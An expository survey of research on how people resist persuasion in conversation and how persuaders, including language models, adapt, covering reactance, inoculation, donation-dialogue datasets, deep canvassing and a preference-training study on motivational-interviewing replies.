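# Persuasion in multi-turn dialogue and whether language models adapt to resistance

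## Resistance to persuasion and what adapting to it means

Persuasion is the attempt to use communication, not force, to change what someone believes, feels or does. Much of it happens in conversation, where the other person can argue, ask questions, change the subject or leave. Large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to write fluent replies, can now hold such conversations. Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025) judged in *Must Read*, a survey of research on computers and persuasion, that the leading models already rivalled human persuaders. Skilled human persuaders change their approach when they meet resistance. Whether language models do the same, and whether it helps them, are separate questions from how often they succeed.

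The persuader is the party trying to bring about a change. The counterpart is the party the persuader is trying to persuade, which may be a person, a program or another language model. Resistance is anything the counterpart does that works against being persuaded.

Suppose a nurse goes round an office asking people to book a flu vaccination. Marta is hostile. She attacks the nurse and the request, snapping, "You lot never give up. Nobody tells me what goes into my body." Owen is indifferent. He shrugs and says, "Flu? I never really think about it." Jun is avoidant. He seems to accept the request but puts it off, saying with a smile, "Good idea, I'll sort it out after the holidays. Have you seen the new canteen?"

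The nurse could reply with a leaflet on how many hospital stays the vaccine prevents. Marta would probably take it as more pressure and dispute the figures, Owen would leave it on his desk, and Jun would agree with every word and still not book. The nurse could instead say that the choice is theirs and that she will not raise it again. That might calm Marta, but it makes it easy for Owen and Jun not to book. Offering a slot at ten past two that afternoon might well work on Jun, but would probably make Marta angrier. Each of these replies is a strategy, meaning a recognisable kind of persuasive step. Adaptation means changing strategy because of what this counterpart has said or done.

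### Four clusters of resistance

Researchers in psychology, marketing, health and politics have mostly studied resistance separately. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015) brought the findings together in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*. They focus on people who do not want to be influenced, leaving out messages that fail for other reasons, such as bad writing, and sort what these people do into four clusters.

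Contesting means arguing with the content of a message, questioning the honesty or competence of its source, or objecting to the technique ("you're trying to make me feel guilty"). Empowerment means strengthening one's existing view without challenging the message. People go over their reasons for the view, think of others who share it, or remind themselves that nothing will change their mind. In biased processing, people take in the message but interpret or weigh it in a way that protects their existing view. During the Clinton-Lewinsky affair, for example, committed Clinton supporters began to attach less weight to honesty in a politician and more to intelligence and leadership. A smoker who accepts that smoking causes lung cancer, but adds that it doesn't run in the family, is also processing the message in a biased way. Avoidance means keeping away from the message by skipping the advert,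 leaving the room or crossing the street to dodge a salesperson.

The paper proposes three motives behind these clusters: a sense of threatened freedom, reluctance to change, and fear of being deceived. It predicts that people who fear deception will mostly contest, those reluctant to change will rely on empowerment and biased processing, and those who feel their freedom is threatened will use both contesting and empowerment. Avoidance can come from any of the motives. These links are proposals, as the authors knew of no study that had tested how different motives lead to different kinds of resistance.

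They also suggest replies to some kinds of resistance. A persuader can raise and answer the likely objections of someone who argues back, or invite someone who is defending themselves to think about other things they value. Much of the evidence comes from adverts and health campaigns, where the persuader cannot see how the audience responds and try something else, as they could in a conversation.

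### Hostility, reactance and inoculation

Marta's reply fits the theory of psychological reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm set out in 1966. *Don't Tread on Me*, a handbook chapter on the theory by Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026), describes reactance as the urge to win back a freedom when someone threatens it or takes it away. The freedom can be anything people believe they are free to do or think. People who feel reactance may do what the persuader argued against, which psychologists call the boomerang effect. When the drinking age rose from 18 to 21, for example, college students who were now under age drank more. People may also turn on whoever made the threat. Even a favour can provoke reactance if the person feels pressed to return it.

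Researchers commonly measure reactance as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts about the message. *Ditch the directives*, a Hong Kong Baptist University summary of a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), reports that forceful commands significantly raised both. But both are only weakly correlated with persuasion. Another summary of pooled results, *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), gives correlations of −0.23 for anger and −0.18 for negative thoughts. Squaring these figures shows that anger is associated with about 5 per cent of the variation in persuasion, and negative thoughts with about 3 per cent. A persuader who stops giving commands therefore removes one obstacle, but probably not the largest. Earlier findings on reactance and persuasion had disagreed, so Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) pooled 35 health studies with 10,658 participants in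 *Words that trigger*.

Reactance also depends on the person. In an experiment that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, researchers told some participants that COVID-19 vaccination was mandatory and others that it was voluntary. The mandatory message produced more reactance than the voluntary one only among people already prone to reactance.

Hostility can have causes other than reactance. Marta may be angry because she suspects that the nurse has a target to meet, which is distrust, or because she has read the research and found it weak, which is scrutiny. Knowles and Linn's *Resistance and Persuasion* (2004) distinguishes reactance from both of these and from inertia. Gentler wording eases reactance but does little for distrust, and someone who is checking the argument wants an answer. Contesting can also be polite. *RESPER* (Dutt, Sinha and colleagues, 2021), which codes seven resisting strategies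 in dialogue, counts some requests for information as a mild form of contesting.

A person who argues back may also have had practice. The psychologist William McGuire compared a confidently held belief that nobody has challenged to a person raised in a germ-free environment, because neither has built any defences. His inoculation theory holds that a small dose of counterarguments, along with their refutation, builds resistance to a stronger attack later. McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis published the first experiment on this in 1961, and *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 679 students in the Netherlands. The experiment used two widely held beliefs, that antibiotics have been of great importance to mankind and that investing in education matters. Some students read essays that raised arguments against these beliefs and refuted them, some read only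 supporting arguments, and some read nothing. Two to seven days later, everyone read a strong attack on both beliefs.

On a 15-point scale, belief fell by 1.40 points among students who had read the refutations, 2.40 among those who had read supporting arguments, and 2.22 among those who had read nothing. On the topic of antibiotics alone, the refutations gave no significant advantage over reading nothing.

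The protection can also be limited to the arguments refuted beforehand. In a follow-up to the original experiment, McGuire tested 168 students at the University of Illinois (*The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, 1961). With no defense, belief after an attack was 9.94 on a 15-point scale. When students had read refutations beforehand, it was 12.16 if the attack used the refuted arguments, but only 9.96 if it used new ones. When they had read both refutations and supporting arguments, it was 11.25 after an attack with new arguments.

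This gives a persuader a reason not to open with a weak argument. Refuting it may inoculate the counterpart, making them harder to persuade with a better argument later. Repeating an argument that the counterpart has already answered seems even worse. Both points go somewhat beyond the evidence, since the students read refutations that someone else had written, about beliefs that people rarely attack.

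### Indifference and involvement

The four clusters describe people with a motive to resist, and none fits Owen well because he is not defending anything. A better guide is work by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo on involvement, meaning how much an issue affects a person's own life. They argue that persuasion can take a central route, in which people weigh the arguments, or a peripheral route, in which they rely on cues such as who is speaking and think little about the issue.

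Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested this on 145 students at the University of Missouri. Every student heard a recording in favour of requiring final-year students to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. Half believed the change might come the next year, when it could affect them, and half that it would come in ten years. The recording gave either eight strong arguments, with statistics, or eight weak ones that relied on opinions and examples. The students also learned that the report behind it came from either a commission under a Princeton professor or a high-school class.

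Among students who might have to sit the exam, strong arguments raised approval by about 1.1 points on a standardised scale compared with weak ones, while the expert source added only about 0.1. Among students the exam would not affect, the expert source added about 0.7 and strong arguments about 0.3. In an experiment by Chaiken (1980), a likable speaker similarly persuaded uninvolved people, while extra arguments did not.

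In the exam study, the uninvolved students remembered as many of the arguments as the involved ones, so someone who can repeat a point back in conversation has not necessarily weighed it. Compared with students who had heard no recording, only the involved students who had heard strong arguments were significantly more in favour. The source's credibility made a difference among the uninvolved students, but there is no clear sign that a credible source persuaded them. Petty and colleagues also cite an earlier review, which concluded that attitude changes made by the peripheral route tend to fade sooner and predict behaviour less well.

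The natural approach to Owen is therefore to find out whether flu could matter to him, perhaps because he lives with an elderly parent, and only then to present the evidence. The experiment supports the second step better than the first, because the researchers told students whether the exam would affect them and did not have to persuade uninterested students to care. Indifference is also easy to misread. If Owen had said that he never catches anything, he would have been playing down his own risk, which is a kind of biased processing and would need a different reply.

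### Avoidance

Jun is a poor match for the avoidance cluster, despite its name, because Fransen and colleagues define avoidance as something people do before a message reaches them, and he has already heard the request. In dialogue, avoidance tends to show up as stalling, which any of the three motives could cause. Jun may dislike being pushed, distrust the vaccine or fear needles, or he may fully intend to go and never get round to it. In that last case he has no belief to change, and a definite appointment would probably help more than another argument. A sensible persuader would ask Jun what is stopping him before choosing an approach.

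People can move from one stance to another. Fransen and colleagues suggest that someone may first avoid a message and turn to other forms of resistance when avoidance fails, and that what they do next may depend on what they have already tried. If the nurse follows Jun down the corridor, Jun may start to resist the way Marta did. A persuader that decides at the start what kind of person it faces, and never revises that judgment, will miss the change.

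### Three tests of adaptation

A change of strategy halfway through a conversation is weak evidence that the persuader is adapting to resistance. A script that always offers facts for three turns and then makes an emotional appeal will look responsive whenever the counterpart happens to object on the third turn. Comparison with conversations in which the counterpart does not resist, or resists at another point, gives better evidence. If the persuader still switches at the same turn, it is following a fixed sequence.

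The second test is whether the change suits the kind of resistance, since a persuader could pass the first by picking a new strategy at random after every objection. Valli and Nai (2022) argue that studying resistance as something people do, and not merely as failed persuasion, lets persuaders tailor their tactics to it. Some evidence that fit matters comes from psychotherapy, where Rosenberg and colleagues report that patients prone to reactance tend to do better with a flexible, less structured therapist, while other patients do better with a clear framework. But this evidence concerns matching a therapist's style to a lasting trait, and other researchers doubt that the trait scales measure much. Whether a reply suits a single remark is harder to study, and researchers who judge a persuader's choice suitable often rely on theory.

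A persuader may adapt at the right moment and in a sensible direction without becoming more persuasive. To test whether adapting helps, researchers need to compare the adaptive persuader with one that has the same facts, fluency and time to talk but does not respond to resistance. If the adaptive version also knows more or writes longer messages, either difference could explain a better result. Knowing the counterpart's age or politics in advance is a further complication, because a message written for a profile is tailored before the counterpart has said anything.

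A high success rate does not show that a persuader adapts to resistance. If 70 out of 100 people would agree to any polite request, a persuader that repeats one friendly message wins those 70 and scores 70 per cent. If 95 would agree, the same persuader scores 95 per cent without doing anything differently. The score does not show what happened when somebody resisted, or how another persuader would have done with the same people. Yet Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems*, found that success rate was the most widely used measure of whether such systems reach their goals. Better results in longer conversations are just as hard to interpret. Bozdag and colleagues cite research in which a language model became more persuasive when it had as few as four turns instead of one. The model could have adapted, or it could have persuaded more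 people because it had time to make more arguments.

### Tools used in the experiments

Many studies simulate the person being persuaded with a language model or another program. Researchers can then choose the kind of resistance and repeat the conversation as often as they like, but the simulation may be persuaded when a person would not be.

A model judge is a language model that scores conversations or labels the strategies in them. Bozdag and colleagues warn that model judges still struggle to detect and classify persuasion reliably, and that persuasive text may also sway them.

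In reinforcement learning, a model tries out replies, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. If the score counts only whether the counterpart agreed, the model may settle on the one move that most often gets agreement.

In preference training, the model learns from pairs of replies in which a person or program has marked one as better. It can learn to adapt to resistance this way only if the reply marked as better depends on the kind of resistance.

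## How people adjust when they meet resistance

People persuading one another are the natural comparison for a language model, and PersuasionForGood is a public dataset of 1,017 typed conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to charity. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Persuasion for Good*. They recruited 1,285 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and had one member of each pair ask the other to give part of their earnings to Save the Children.

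One person in each pair was randomly assigned to be the persuader. Persuaders received tips on persuasion strategies, with example sentences, while their counterparts knew only that the conversation would be about a charity. Each person had to take at least ten turns. Afterwards, both privately entered how much they wanted to give, up to their full payment for the task. Of the counterparts, 545 (54 per cent) gave something.

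In the 300 conversations that the researchers studied most closely, 236 counterparts agreed to donate, but at the private step 88 of them gave nothing and 22 gave less than they had promised. Jun, who agrees with the nurse but never books, resembles the 88 who gave nothing. A persuader who counted only agreements would overestimate their success.

Whether someone donated is a safer measure than how much they donated, because the reported amounts vary widely. The original paper reports a mean donation of $0.35, and a later analysis of the same conversations reports $2.17. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) reports $39.74 for a subset of 300, which seems too high given that participants could donate no more than their pay for a short online task.

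Research assistants labelled every sentence the persuaders wrote in those 300 conversations, using a list of ten strategies. Seven are appeals, in which persuaders gave reasons and evidence, tried to evoke emotions such as empathy or guilt, vouched for the charity's record, told personal stories, offered to donate their own money, explained how the donation would work, or suggested starting with a small sum. The other three are questions about whether the other person knew the charity, what they thought of it, and personal matters such as whether they had children.

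Persuaders tended to ask whether the counterpart knew the charity within the first three turns, and they vouched for it early on. Reasons and emotional appeals were common in the middle, and practical details came towards the end. Someone following a rough script would produce much the same pattern. The persuaders were also not experts. *Social Influence Dialogue Systems* (Chawla, Shi and colleagues, 2022) points out that the average person often uses poor strategies in tasks like this, which is a problem for any program that learns by imitating ordinary people.

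### What the counterparts did

The original researchers concentrated on the persuaders. For RESPER, Dutt and colleagues labelled how the people being persuaded resisted in 530 of the same conversations. Four of them worked from a flowchart, labelling a few conversations independently, comparing results and revising the chart. After four rounds, their agreement reached 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They then divided up the remaining conversations, so only one person labelled each of those.

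The table lists the seven resisting strategies. In the last column, a positive number means the strategy was associated with refusing to donate, and an asterisk marks the two statistically significant associations.

| Resisting strategy | What the counterpart does | Share of counterparts' utterances | Link with refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information inquiry | Asks for facts about the charity, out of doubt or to stall | 7.2% | 0.18* |
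| Personal choice | States a preference, such as volunteering instead | 2.5% | 0.15 |
| Counter-argument | Disputes a claim or says that others should pay | 2.3% | −0.01 |
| Source derogation | Doubts that the charity is honest or competent | 2.2% | 0.04 |
| Hesitance | Is unsure, or promises to donate later | 1.8% | 0.34 |
| Self-pity | Gives their own circumstances as a reason | 1.6% | 0.10 |
| Self-assertion | Refuses outright without giving a reason | 0.9% | 0.84* |

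Nearly 82 per cent of what the counterparts wrote fitted none of these resisting strategies. Some people were happy to donate and never resisted. An indifferent person could look much like a willing one, because the scheme does not count "OK" or "I see" as resistance. It would probably identify Marta and Jun as resisting, but not Owen.

Arguing back had almost no link with refusing. This fits the idea that someone who argues is at least considering the request, but counter-arguments were rare enough that a modest link could have gone undetected. Self-assertion had the strongest link with refusing, but this is less informative than it seems because a self-assertive reply such as "Not today" is more or less a refusal already.

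The same problem affects another of the paper's findings. A program given only the sequence of resisting strategies predicted donations slightly better than one given only the persuader's strategies, scoring 0.62 against 0.59 on a measure where 1 is perfect. A program given both scored 0.65. The counterpart's side of the conversation clearly contains useful information, but some of that information is the person's decision about whether to donate.

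Dutt and colleagues also labelled 800 conversations in which people haggled over second-hand goods. Resistance was much more common than in the donation task, as both sides were told to negotiate. Nearly 16 per cent of buyers' utterances were hesitant, compared with under 2 per cent of their counterparts' in the donation task. Prices tended to be lower when buyers refused flatly and higher when they hesitated. The researchers counted a buyer who asks "would you be willing to take $50 for it?" as hesitant. That question leaves room for a better offer, so a seller who took it for stalling like Jun's would be misreading it.

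### Strategies and donations

If some strategies worked much better than others, donations should depend on which ones persuaders used. Of the ten strategies in the original study, only explaining how the donation would work had a significant link to donations. Wang and colleagues suggested that clear instructions may make giving easier, or that people who already wanted to give may have asked how to do it.

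Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) studied the same question with far more data in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* They had three language models label all 10,600 of the persuaders' turns, choosing from 41 strategies in 11 categories. An expert who checked 100 of the main model's labels accepted 84. However, all three models chose the same strategy for only 34 per cent of turns.

The categories a persuader used explained only about 1.5 per cent of the variation in whether the counterpart donated, on a standard but approximate measure. Adding how positive and how interested the counterpart sounded raised that to about 8 per cent. What a persuader says may still matter, because the conversations did not differ much in the strategies used. A typical persuader used four or five, and most conversations contained some appeal to morals or values. The analysis also ignored order, so it treated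 two persuaders who used the same strategies as identical even if one had answered each objection and the other had ignored them all.

Of the 22 individual strategies common enough to test, only guilt was associated with significantly fewer donations. In the 104 conversations that the main model labelled as containing an attempt to induce guilt, such as "Don't you want to help stop that?", 32.7 per cent of counterparts donated, compared with 56.0 per cent in the rest. The gap was almost the same size using the other two models' labels, though they flagged only about a third as many conversations. Reciprocity, which includes offers to match a donation, was associated with more giving: 72.2 per cent of counterparts donated when it was used, compared with 52.2 per cent when it was not.

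Appeals to guilt could well provoke reactance, and the replies that followed them were much less positive than average. But the effect varied with timing. Counterparts donated in 45.9 per cent of conversations where guilt first appeared early, 34.3 per cent where it first appeared in the middle and 15.6 per cent where it first appeared late. Only the last figure differed significantly from conversations without guilt. Late guilt may be especially harmful or, as Petrova and colleagues acknowledge, persuaders may turn to guilt when everything else has failed.

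### Why correlations cannot settle it

Comparing donation rates with and without a tactic can be misleading when persuaders use the tactic on people who are already reluctant. Suppose that 80 of 100 willing people and 30 of 100 reluctant people will donate whatever the persuader says. Persuaders try guilt on 40 of the reluctant people and none of the willing ones. Of those 40, 12 donate (30 per cent), compared with 98 of the other 160 people (61 per cent). Guilt seems to lower the donation rate by 31 percentage points, although in this example it has no effect.

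Guilt could even be helping. If it persuaded another four of those 40 reluctant people, their donation rate would rise to 40 per cent but still be far below 61 per cent. The better persuaders are at saving a strategy for difficult people, the worse that strategy will look in the data, so a persuader who adapts well could appear to be choosing badly.

When Petrova and colleagues controlled for how positive and interested counterparts sounded, the link between guilt and lower giving weakened but remained significant. This control helps only a little, though. They measured mood over the whole conversation, including what counterparts wrote after the persuader tried guilt, so the mood may be partly a result of the guilt. The measure also leaves out any reluctance that polite counterparts kept to themselves.

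The same difficulty arises outside fundraising. *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) gives the example of counsellors who say "you're welcome" after a client thanks them. The phrase will be more common in conversations that went well, but telling counsellors to say it more often would achieve nothing.

One study examined Crisis Text Line, an American service where volunteer counsellors text with people in distress. Counsellors choose their own shifts, but the service assigns conversations at random within each shift, so comparing counsellors on the same shift removes much of the difference between their clients. The researchers also measured each counsellor's habits in one set of conversations and their results in another, so that a cheerful client could not make a counsellor look both positive and effective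 in the same conversation. Simpler comparisons often overstated the effect of counsellors' habits.

This method can help a service decide which counsellors should take more conversations, but it cannot show what would have happened if a counsellor had changed strategy at a particular moment. To find that out, researchers would have to wait until a counterpart resisted and then randomly assign the persuader to switch strategy or keep the same one. That is hard to arrange with human persuaders, who tend to react before researchers can assign them a strategy. Most experiments on human persuasion instead assign a whole approach at the start. They can show whether an approach works, but they provide less evidence about when to switch to it.

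### Listening to people who disagree

The standard advice for dealing with someone like Marta is to listen first. Counsellors do this in motivational interviewing, which draws out clients' own reasons for change, and hostage negotiators do it too. The behavioural change stairway model, which grew out of the work of FBI crisis negotiators, has five steps: active listening, empathy, rapport, influence and behavioural change. Active listening includes paraphrasing what the person has said, naming the emotion they seem to feel, and asking open questions. The negotiator asks for something only after building rapport, and goes back down the steps if the person becomes hostile again.

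This is real adaptation, because how fast the negotiator moves depends on how the other person responds. But the model comes from experience, and a controlled experiment would be unethical because it would mean assigning some hostage-takers to negotiators who refuse to listen. Researchers also can't tell from a peaceful ending which step made the difference, or whether the person would have given up anyway.

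Political campaigners have tested a similar idea in controlled experiments. In deep canvassing, a canvasser visits a voter, asks for their views, listens without judging and swaps personal stories with them. *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) studied conversations of about ten minutes in Miami, in which 56 canvassers tried to reduce prejudice against transgender people. The canvassers asked voters about a time when others had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to connect it with what transgender people go through. Other voters, chosen at random, talked about recycling instead.

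The canvassers reached 501 voters. On a scale of warmth towards transgender people, those who had the conversation about prejudice ended up about ten points higher than those who had talked about recycling, and they were still more accepting three months later. An earlier canvassing study by Michael LaCour and Donald Green had also reported lasting effects, but the journal *Science* retracted it in May 2015, according to PBS's *Face-to-face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says*. The Miami study was a new experiment with its own data.

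*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three experiments, with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters, that help show which part of a persuasive conversation works. In the first, on unauthorised immigrants, some canvassers used only arguments, while others used the same arguments but also listened without judgement and exchanged stories with the voter. Arguments alone had no detectable effect on attitudes, but the fuller conversation reduced hostility to immigrants by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months.

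That is a small change, roughly enough to move a voter from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. The other two experiments, on attitudes to transgender people, found effects of 0.08 and 0.04, the smaller one from telephone conversations. Kalla and Broockman argue that giving way can threaten people's view of themselves because it means admitting they were wrong. A respectful listener reduces the threat, and a story gives people less to argue with than a claim does.

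This explanation has two parts, which these experiments always tested together. *Listen for a change?* describes an experiment that separated them. Trained professional canvassers had video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration. The experiment randomly varied whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser listened attentively and without judgement.

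The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and the effect lasted at least five weeks. Good listening improved participants' opinion of the canvasser and made them think harder about what they heard, but the story was just as persuasive without it.

Other studies had similar results. *Harmony in Political Discourse* (2025) found that good listening made people more open towards political opponents but did not change their political attitudes. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, separated parts of the storytelling that earlier experiments had combined. Their evidence favours what they call perspective-getting, or hearing about the experiences of someone from the other group. Whether voters also talk about their own experiences seems to matter less.

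The usual explanation of deep canvassing, that listening opens people's minds and so makes them easier to persuade, therefore looks weaker. Listening may still be worth the effort with someone as angry as Marta. The participants in the video experiment had agreed to take part and stayed for the conversation, whereas Marta might walk off. If listening keeps her talking, the nurse has a chance to persuade her. An experiment in which almost everyone stays to the end would not detect that benefit.

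Deep canvassing shows that a conversation designed with resistance in mind can work better than arguments alone, but not how much canvassers gain by changing course when a particular voter resists. Canvassers follow a plan, asking for views and exchanging stories whether or not the voter objects. Voters who oppose a policy are also not necessarily hostile to the person at the door.

### Small requests and personal relevance

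When someone offers little resistance, persuaders often start with a request so small that agreeing takes almost no thought, and then ask for more. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique. The usual explanation is that people who have agreed once begin to see themselves as the kind of person who helps.

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the classic experiments in 1966. In one, they telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked them to let a team of five or six men into their home for two hours to list their household products. Only 22 per cent of the women who received just this request agreed, compared with 53 per cent of those who had answered a few questions about soap for the same caller three days earlier.

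Later research weakened the case for the technique. In a 1983 meta-analysis, Arthur Beaman and colleagues concluded that the effect was real but weak, and that nearly half the studies had found no effect or the opposite one. In a 1999 experiment, Tanya Chartrand and colleagues found that when the same person made the second request straight after the first, people were less likely to agree than if they had heard only the larger request. The technique may therefore backfire within a single conversation, where both requests usually come from the same person within minutes.

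The donation conversations also provide little evidence that foot-in-the-door works. Wang and colleagues found almost no link between the technique and giving, though many of the sentences they counted were remarks such as "even a small help is a lot", after which the persuader made no larger request. Petrova and colleagues found that counterparts tended to reply warmly to the technique, but they had only 41 replies to analyze, and persuaders may have tried it mainly on people who already sounded friendly.

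Persuaders can instead try to make the request matter to the person, an approach that the exam experiment by Petty and colleagues supports. In the donation task, persuaders sometimes asked questions that could have helped with this, such as whether the other person had children, but asking them was not linked to giving overall.

Wang and colleagues found that some strategies were associated with more donations among people with certain personalities. Emotional appeals, for example, seemed to work better on extroverts. But the researchers tested dozens of such combinations on 252 people, so some would have looked significant by chance, and they warned against reading too much into the results. A question about children helps little unless the persuader uses the answer, which the analysis did not measure.

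### Freedom to refuse

Someone who feels pushed may respond better when the persuader stops pushing. In the "but you are free" technique, the persuader makes a request and adds that the person is free to say no. In 2000 Nicolas Guéguen and Alexandre Pascual reported a small experiment in France in which a stranger asked passers-by for money for the bus. Ten per cent gave something when the stranger simply asked, compared with 47.5 per cent when the stranger added that they were free to accept or refuse.

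Most persuaders should expect a smaller effect from one sentence. Christopher Carpenter's 2013 meta-analysis of 42 studies found that the technique generally increased agreement but worked less well when people did not have to act on their decision immediately. The weak link between reactance and persuasion is another reason to expect modest gains.

The technique makes good sense for Marta. The nurse loses nothing by using it, and it directly addresses Marta's complaint that other people are telling her what to do.

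Jun's case is harder. Reminding him that he can refuse might let him say what is really bothering him, but a vaccination after the holidays is a delayed action, and Carpenter found the technique weaker for those. The nurse could tell him that the choice is his and then offer him the slot at ten past two, which would at least let him act on his answer the same day.

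## Counselling clients who argue against change

The nurse wants people to do something they had not asked about. A counsellor usually starts from a better position, because the client has come to talk about something they might change, such as drinking or smoking. Most clients have mixed feelings about changing. In the same conversation they give reasons for changing, which counsellors call change talk, and reasons for staying as they are, called sustain talk.

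Motivational interviewing, a counselling style from the 1980s, builds on the client's own reasons for changing. The counsellor asks open questions and reflects back what the client has said, so that the client makes the case for change. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes four tasks: engaging the client, focusing on a topic, evoking reasons for change, and planning. Clients are rarely ready to plan before they have talked through the reasons for and against change, so a counsellor who asks for a quit date in the first few minutes has moved to planning too soon.

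Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* that motivational interviewing works better than no treatment for alcohol, tobacco and cannabis use. But most trials did not check whether the counsellors followed the method, so it is unclear which part of it helped.

When a client argues against change, a counsellor using this method should "roll with resistance". This means reflecting the client's position accurately, making clear that the decision belongs to the client, and keeping the possible change in view.

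A woman who came to discuss her drinking might say, "It's only five or six beers, and that's spread over a whole evening." A counsellor could give in and say, "That doesn't sound like much. Maybe there's nothing to worry about." Or the counsellor could confront her by saying, "Five or six is binge drinking. You need to cut down before it damages your liver." A counsellor who rolls with resistance might say, "You pace yourself, so it doesn't feel like heavy drinking. It's your call what to do about it. What made you want to talk about it today?" This reply accepts her description of the evening but keeps her drinking open for discussion.

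Giving in to a client and confronting them are opposite mistakes, so a counsellor who tries hard to avoid one could make the other. *Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) tested whether this happens to language models in training.

### Scoring a reply to sustain talk

The test used AnnoMI, a public collection of 133 expert-labelled transcripts of demonstration counselling sessions. Chen and colleagues found 452 points where the client used sustain talk, and had models write the counsellor's next reply at each one. They used 298 of these points for training, 12 for development and 142 for testing, with no topic appearing in more than one group.

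A model judge scored replies from 0 to 3 on two scales, which the researchers based on a standard manual for assessing motivational interviewing.

| Score | Goal persistence | Relational attunement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Abandons the change, for example by agreeing that it is unnecessary | Argues, warns or gives orders |
| 1 | Drifts, with no link to the change | Offers general sympathy that misses what the client said |
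| 2 | Keeps the change in the conversation | Reflects the client's position accurately |
| 3 | Also opens a specific way to explore it | Reflects the feeling underneath, or states the client's freedom to choose |

A reply that scores at least 2 on both attunement and persistence counts as rolling with resistance. High attunement with low persistence counts as giving in, and high persistence with low attunement counts as confrontation. The persistence scale measures a reply's direction but not its force, so a lecture can score 3.

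At first, two judges from different model families agreed at only 0.33, where 1 is perfect, on persistence, meaning whether a reply kept the change in the conversation. The researchers then required the judge to quote the words that did this, and agreement rose to 0.60, although on a different set of replies.

### How the models failed before training

Chen and colleagues tested three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. In the prompt, they told each model that it was a counsellor, gave the topic and the client's reason for coming, and asked for a short reply. They did not mention motivational interviewing.

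| Model | Rolled with resistance | Confronted | Gave in | Low on both scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 51.5% | 34.8% | 8.5% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.6% | 60.4% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.7% | 24.3% | 7.2% | 13.7% |

When clients argued against change, these models mostly lectured or gave unrequested advice rather than giving in, despite language models' reputation for agreeing with their users. Weak human counsellors seem to make the same mistake. In the AnnoMI sessions that experts rated as poor, counsellors' replies to sustain talk averaged 0.49 on attunement, compared with 1.56 in the good sessions, but scored slightly higher on persistence.

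### Training against one failure

The researchers then used direct preference optimization, a common method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The preferred replies always came from the same pool, but the rejected replies were confrontational in one training set and gave in to the client in another.

In one pair, the client did not know where to begin. The preferred reply acknowledged how overwhelming that can feel and asked what seemed most important. The rejected reply told the client to set a quit date within a week or two and recommended an inpatient programme. Both scored 3 on persistence, but the preferred reply scored 3 on attunement and the rejected one scored 0.

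Training adjusts the model to reduce a quantity called the loss, averaged over all the pairs. For one pair it is:

loss = −log σ(β(a − b))

a = log [π(preferred reply | conversation) / π_ref(preferred reply | conversation)]

b = log [π(rejected reply | conversation) / π_ref(rejected reply | conversation)]

π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a reply, and π_ref is the probability that the original model assigned. So *a* measures how much more likely the preferred reply has become since training began, and *b* measures the same for the rejected reply. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The setting β, which was 0.5 in the main runs, controls how close the model stays to the original during training.

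Before training, *a* and *b* are both 0, and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.41. It falls by the same amount if the preferred reply's probability stays the same and the rejected one's drops to a quarter. The model can therefore do well in training by learning what to avoid, and the loss doesn't determine what it will write instead.

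A confrontational reply often keeps the conversation on change. "You need to set a quit date" is pushy, but it is also about quitting. Chen and colleagues argue that pushing the client and persisting with the subject of change are so closely linked that training a model to do less of one makes it do less of the other.

### What training changed

Qwen3-8B scored close to the maximum on the test conversations even before training, which left little room to see an improvement. The researchers therefore had another model judge whether the original or the trained model's reply was better on each scale. In the table, 0.5 means no difference from the original, a tie counts as half a win, and the brackets give 95 per cent intervals.

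| Version of Qwen3-8B | Persistence | Attunement |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against confrontation | 0.40 (0.35–0.45) | 0.61 (0.56–0.65) |
| Trained against giving in | 0.52 (0.44–0.60) | 0.53 (0.45–0.62) |
| Trained against both | 0.42 (0.34–0.51) | 0.58 (0.50–0.66) |
| Trained only to imitate good replies | 0.35 (0.28–0.43) | 0.52 (0.44–0.60) |
| Untrained, with one extra instruction | 0.45 (0.37–0.53) | 0.81 (0.74–0.87) |

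Training against confrontation made the model more attuned and less persistent. Phrases such as "you should" and "have you considered" appeared in 22 per cent of its replies, down from 31 per cent. The trade-off became steeper when the researchers set β to 0.05, which let the model differ more from the original. Persistence fell to 0.26 and attunement rose to 0.73.

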